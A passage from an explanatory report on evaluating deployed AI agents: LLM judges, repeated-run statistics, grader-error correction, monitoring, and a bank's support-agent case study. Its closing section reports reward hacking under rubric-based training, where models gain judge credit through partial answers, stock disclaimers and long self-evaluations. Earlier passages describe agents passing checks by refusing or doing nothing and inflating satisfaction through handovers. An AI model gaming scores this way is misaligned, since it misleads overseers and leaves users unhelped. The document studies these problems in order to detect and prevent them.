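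The judge also had no suitable category for most of the problems it recorded. Of 114 notes about order confirmations or the contents of the cart, 113 came with a failing score for brand voice. A manager reading those scores would have tried to improve the agent's tone when the fault was in how it handled orders. The count of 23 defects comes from one analyst's review, and the test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere. But any team can check for this fault by putting a ticket with a known vulnerability through its release process and seeing whether the gate stops it.

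### Passing by doing nothing

An agent can satisfy all three criteria without helping anyone. A polite refusal, code that does nothing and an empty summary all pass. On the ticket, "I am sorry that you had to write to us twice. I can't help with this" would pass all four tone checks. Each criterion therefore needs to be paired with a measure of completed work.

| Criterion | How an inactive agent passes | Measure of completed work |
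|---|---|---|
| Tone | Refuses politely | Has the agent solved the customer's problem? |
| Secure code | Writes a function that does nothing | Do ordinary archives import correctly? |
| Faithful summary | Writes nothing | How many of the required points does the summary cover? |

The functional-and-secure rate already measures whether the agent completed the work, but tone and faithfulness scores usually don't. A team could set a release threshold for completed work, or count a reply as successful only if it is courteous and solves the problem.

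An agent should sometimes refuse a request, for example when a customer asks for another company's invoices. A test that rewarded only completed work would push agents towards doing too much. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search. Testing only questions that need a search can produce an agent that searches for almost everything, so Anthropic's team added questions that the model should answer without searching. A set of support tickets should likewise include some that the agent should decline.

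### Messages, code changes and claims

The three scores may use different units, so they need a common one before anyone averages them. Suppose 95% of an agent's messages are courteous and it sends four messages per ticket. If its lapses are independent, only about 81% of its tickets will be courteous throughout, so the same agent can score 0.95 per message and 0.81 per ticket. For a release decision, the ticket is usually the best unit, since a customer experiences the whole conversation and one bad code change can expose the service.

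Mixing units can make a published figure impossible to interpret. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card didn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers couldn't work out how often a user would receive one.

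### Repeated runs

A single success on the ticket is weak evidence, because the next run may fail. The measure pass^k is the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. If the chance is p for each run and the runs are independent:

pass^k = p^k

If each run succeeds with probability p = 0.75, the chance that all three runs succeed, pass^3, is 0.75³, or about 42%. A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which is about 98% for three runs. Pass@k suits a programmer who can pick the best of three drafts, but it doesn't suit customer service, where the customer gets only the reply that the agent sends.

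A team has to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 75%, and its average pass^3 is 56%, but cubing the 75% would give 42%. Repeated runs also don't replace new tasks. Ten runs of one ticket show how consistently the agent handles that ticket, but Chatrath and colleagues don't count them as ten independent cases.

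### When no failures appear

Some failures are so rare that a test may not contain any. If an agent fails at rate p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3% after 100 clean runs. Kaur calculates that it takes 299 clean runs to lower that bound to 1% and about 2,995 to lower it to 0.1%.

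If the agent on the ticket wrote 300 summaries without inventing a customer confirmation, it could still invent one in 1% of summaries. At 10,000 tickets a month, that would be 100 invented confirmations a month. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies volume by failure rate, and notes that the result depends on what counts as a failure.

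The rule also assumes independent runs. If the 300 tickets are ten variations on each of 30 templates, results within a template will probably be similar. If the correlation within a template is 0.1, the 300 runs carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1.9%. The bound also applies only to tickets like those tested, so testing 300 harmless archives doesn't show how the agent's code handles a malicious one.

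Running more ordinary tests soon becomes impractical for very rare failures, since ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a failure. One alternative is to test more heavily where failures are likely. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this with simple maths problems, then adjusts the result for the uneven sampling. On one type of problem, the method could distinguish a failure rate of 0.025% from one of 0.061%.

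Deliberate attacks can also be much more informative than ordinary tests. Kaur imagines an attack procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt would lower the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of nine. But if an expert tries a hundred variations, each based on the last result, together they count as only one attempt.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

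All these calculations assume that the grader is right. An LLM judge will miss some failures and report others that aren't there. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it catches, and its specificity is the share of sound work it passes. If a team knows both, it can estimate the true failure rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 marks 8% of summaries as unfaithful. The estimated true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.03 / 0.75, which is 4%. If 40 of 1,000 summaries are unfaithful, the judge would catch 32 of them and wrongly flag 48 of the 960 faithful ones, for a total of 80, or 8%.

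*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Researchers now apply it to LLM judges. Its accuracy depends on the estimates that go into it. If the team measured specificity on 100 faithful summaries and the judge passed 95, the true specificity could plausibly be from 0.89 to 0.98. The corrected failure rate could then be from 0% to almost 8%. With 1,000 faithful summaries, the range would be about 2% to 5.6%.

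*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. It also recommends dividing the human labelling unevenly between sound and faulty work, with more labels going to whichever contributes more to the uncertainty. When failures are rare, most labels should usually go to sound work, because even a small false alarm rate can produce more flags than the real failures do.

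A team can also leave the scores alone and adjust the release limit, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. With the same judge, a true limit of 5% unfaithful summaries corresponds to an observed limit of 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.05, or 8.75%. The agent with an observed rate of 8% would be under that limit, though a careful team would still leave a margin for chance.

Mistakes in the human labels carry over into the correction. If the people who check the judge overlook a false sentence in an otherwise accurate summary, the formula estimates how often they would fail a summary, not how often summaries are unfaithful. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for this, but only if the labelers' error rates are known and their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's.

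The correction cannot help when a grader reports no defects. With a specificity of 0.95, an observed rate of zero gives a negative estimate. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with the coffee agent's gate, because no formula could recover the 23 defects from a result of zero. A team in that position has to read some conversations itself.

### Monitoring a released agent

Tests before release cover only the situations that the team thought of. Monitoring shows how the agent behaves with real customers, but Anthropic warns that problems reach those customers before the team knows about them, and that live conversations come without correct answers to grade against. Few people complain, and those who do mostly report serious failures, so complaints miss many other problems.

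The company needs to sample conversations and have people grade some of them. A random sample gives an unbiased failure rate but may contain few serious cases. A sample that favours risky tickets contains more of them, but its raw failure rate is too high. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) corrects for this by weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection.

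Suppose 500 of 10,000 tickets involve uploaded files. The company checks half of these and 2% of the other 9,500. It finds 10 failures among the 250 tickets with files and 2 among the 190 others. Each failure with files represents 2 failures in the full set, and each of the others represents 50, so the estimate is 10 × 2 + 2 × 50 = 120 failures, or 1.2%. Dividing the 12 failures by the 440 tickets checked would have given 2.7%. The people checking the judge should use tickets from the same sample, since the judge's error rate may be different on tickets with files.

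For code, the company can scan every change that the agent merges, compare the findings from before and after the change, and have an engineer confirm the serious ones. When the scanner's rules change, the company should also rescan some older changes, because otherwise the effect of a new rule could look like a decline in the agent's work. If someone later finds a vulnerability that the agent introduced, the team can turn it into a test that every future version must pass.

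The team should also recheck a judge whenever it changes the judge's model or instructions. The audit of essay scoring found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded much more strictly than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so replacing a judge with its successor can move a score even if the agent hasn't changed. Running the judge on a fixed set of human-graded tickets will reveal this. The team should add new tickets to the set when the agent's work changes.

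### Customer support at a bank with 100 million users

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests and releases its support agents. LLM judges score each new version on real or simulated conversations. Versions that score well go to 1–5% of customers at first, and the bank increases the share if the results are good.

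The bank built five judges for its main example, an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. The judges covered reissued cards, verification of the customer's input, use of delivery data, conciseness and whether the agent had fully resolved the problem. Three analysts labelled each example, and a program then refined the judges' instructions. After that, the four judges with published results were between 73% and 89% accurate.

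The input verification judge's 89% accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The judge had only 90 labelled examples, and 30% of them, or 27, were set aside for the final test. It got 24 of those right, but always giving the more common answer would have got 21 right. The published margin of error is zero, but it covers only repeated runs on the same examples.

The bank then tested new agents against existing versions in conversations with live customers. It measured satisfaction by asking customers afterward how likely they were to recommend the service. It also measured the self-service rate, the share of problems solved without a human agent. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

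| Agent | Change in satisfaction | Change in self-service rate | Satisfaction compared with expert human agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |

Gupta and colleagues note that an agent can raise its satisfaction score by handing difficult cases and frustrated customers to people. The second measure, the self-service rate, guards against this. Both measures rose in four of the five domains, so more handovers can't easily explain the gains there. In the fifth, product explanations, the self-service rate fell slightly, which the bank attributes to temporary technical failures.

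Versions of the card-delivery agent with fewer failures in testing also had more satisfied customers. The two best versions had failure rates about 20 to 25 percentage points below the first version's. This is encouraging evidence that pre-release tests can predict results after release. But the evidence comes from 11 versions of one agent, and the bank had used the test scores to exclude weak versions. Later versions could also do more, such as reissuing a card, which would improve both failure rates and customer satisfaction.

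The bank runs its full set of tests before changing an agent's underlying model. When it moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the new model answered without looking up the customer's data unless told to, and adding one instruction fixed this. Only part of the study applies to the three criteria. Some judges checked empathy and the use of account data, but the agents didn't write code. Also, a satisfied customer may not know the agent has failed.

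### Training agents on the scores

Developers increasingly use rubric scores to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model may then learn to get higher scores without writing better answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. One LLM judge supplied the training scores, and three stronger ones rechecked them. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned rubric credit on medical questions early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

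The most common mistake, accounting for 36% of the wrongly given credits, was to accept an answer that met only part of a requirement. The three-part question on the contact-centre form makes this mistake more likely, so three separate questions would be safer.

A better judge can't fix a faulty rubric. When the researchers compared the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original on medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of them, while the same judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness and 2.91 lower on conciseness. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised errors.

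The judges without a rubric were also language models, and some of their preference may reflect a bias against long answers. But the trained model's answers also contained more incorrect claims. An agent trained on how many required points its case summaries cover could similarly add claims that the record doesn't support. Training only on faithfulness could instead make the summaries very short.

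Tone scores are easy to exploit too. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a medical rubric that rewards advice to consult a doctor, which a model can satisfy with a stock disclaimer. A stock apology would likewise pass the ticket's first tone check. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by He and colleagues in which models fooled the judge by writing long evaluations of their own answers.

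Researchers have proposed several partial remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model can't keep optimising for the same criteria. Leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs weaknesses in the rubric before training begins. Stopping early can also help. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the weak judge, the model's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but this decline didn't show in the training judge's scores.

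A company that trains its agent on these criteria therefore needs different graders for the release decision. It could use a tone judge from another model family, attacks absent from the agent's training, and summaries that people have checked claim by claim.
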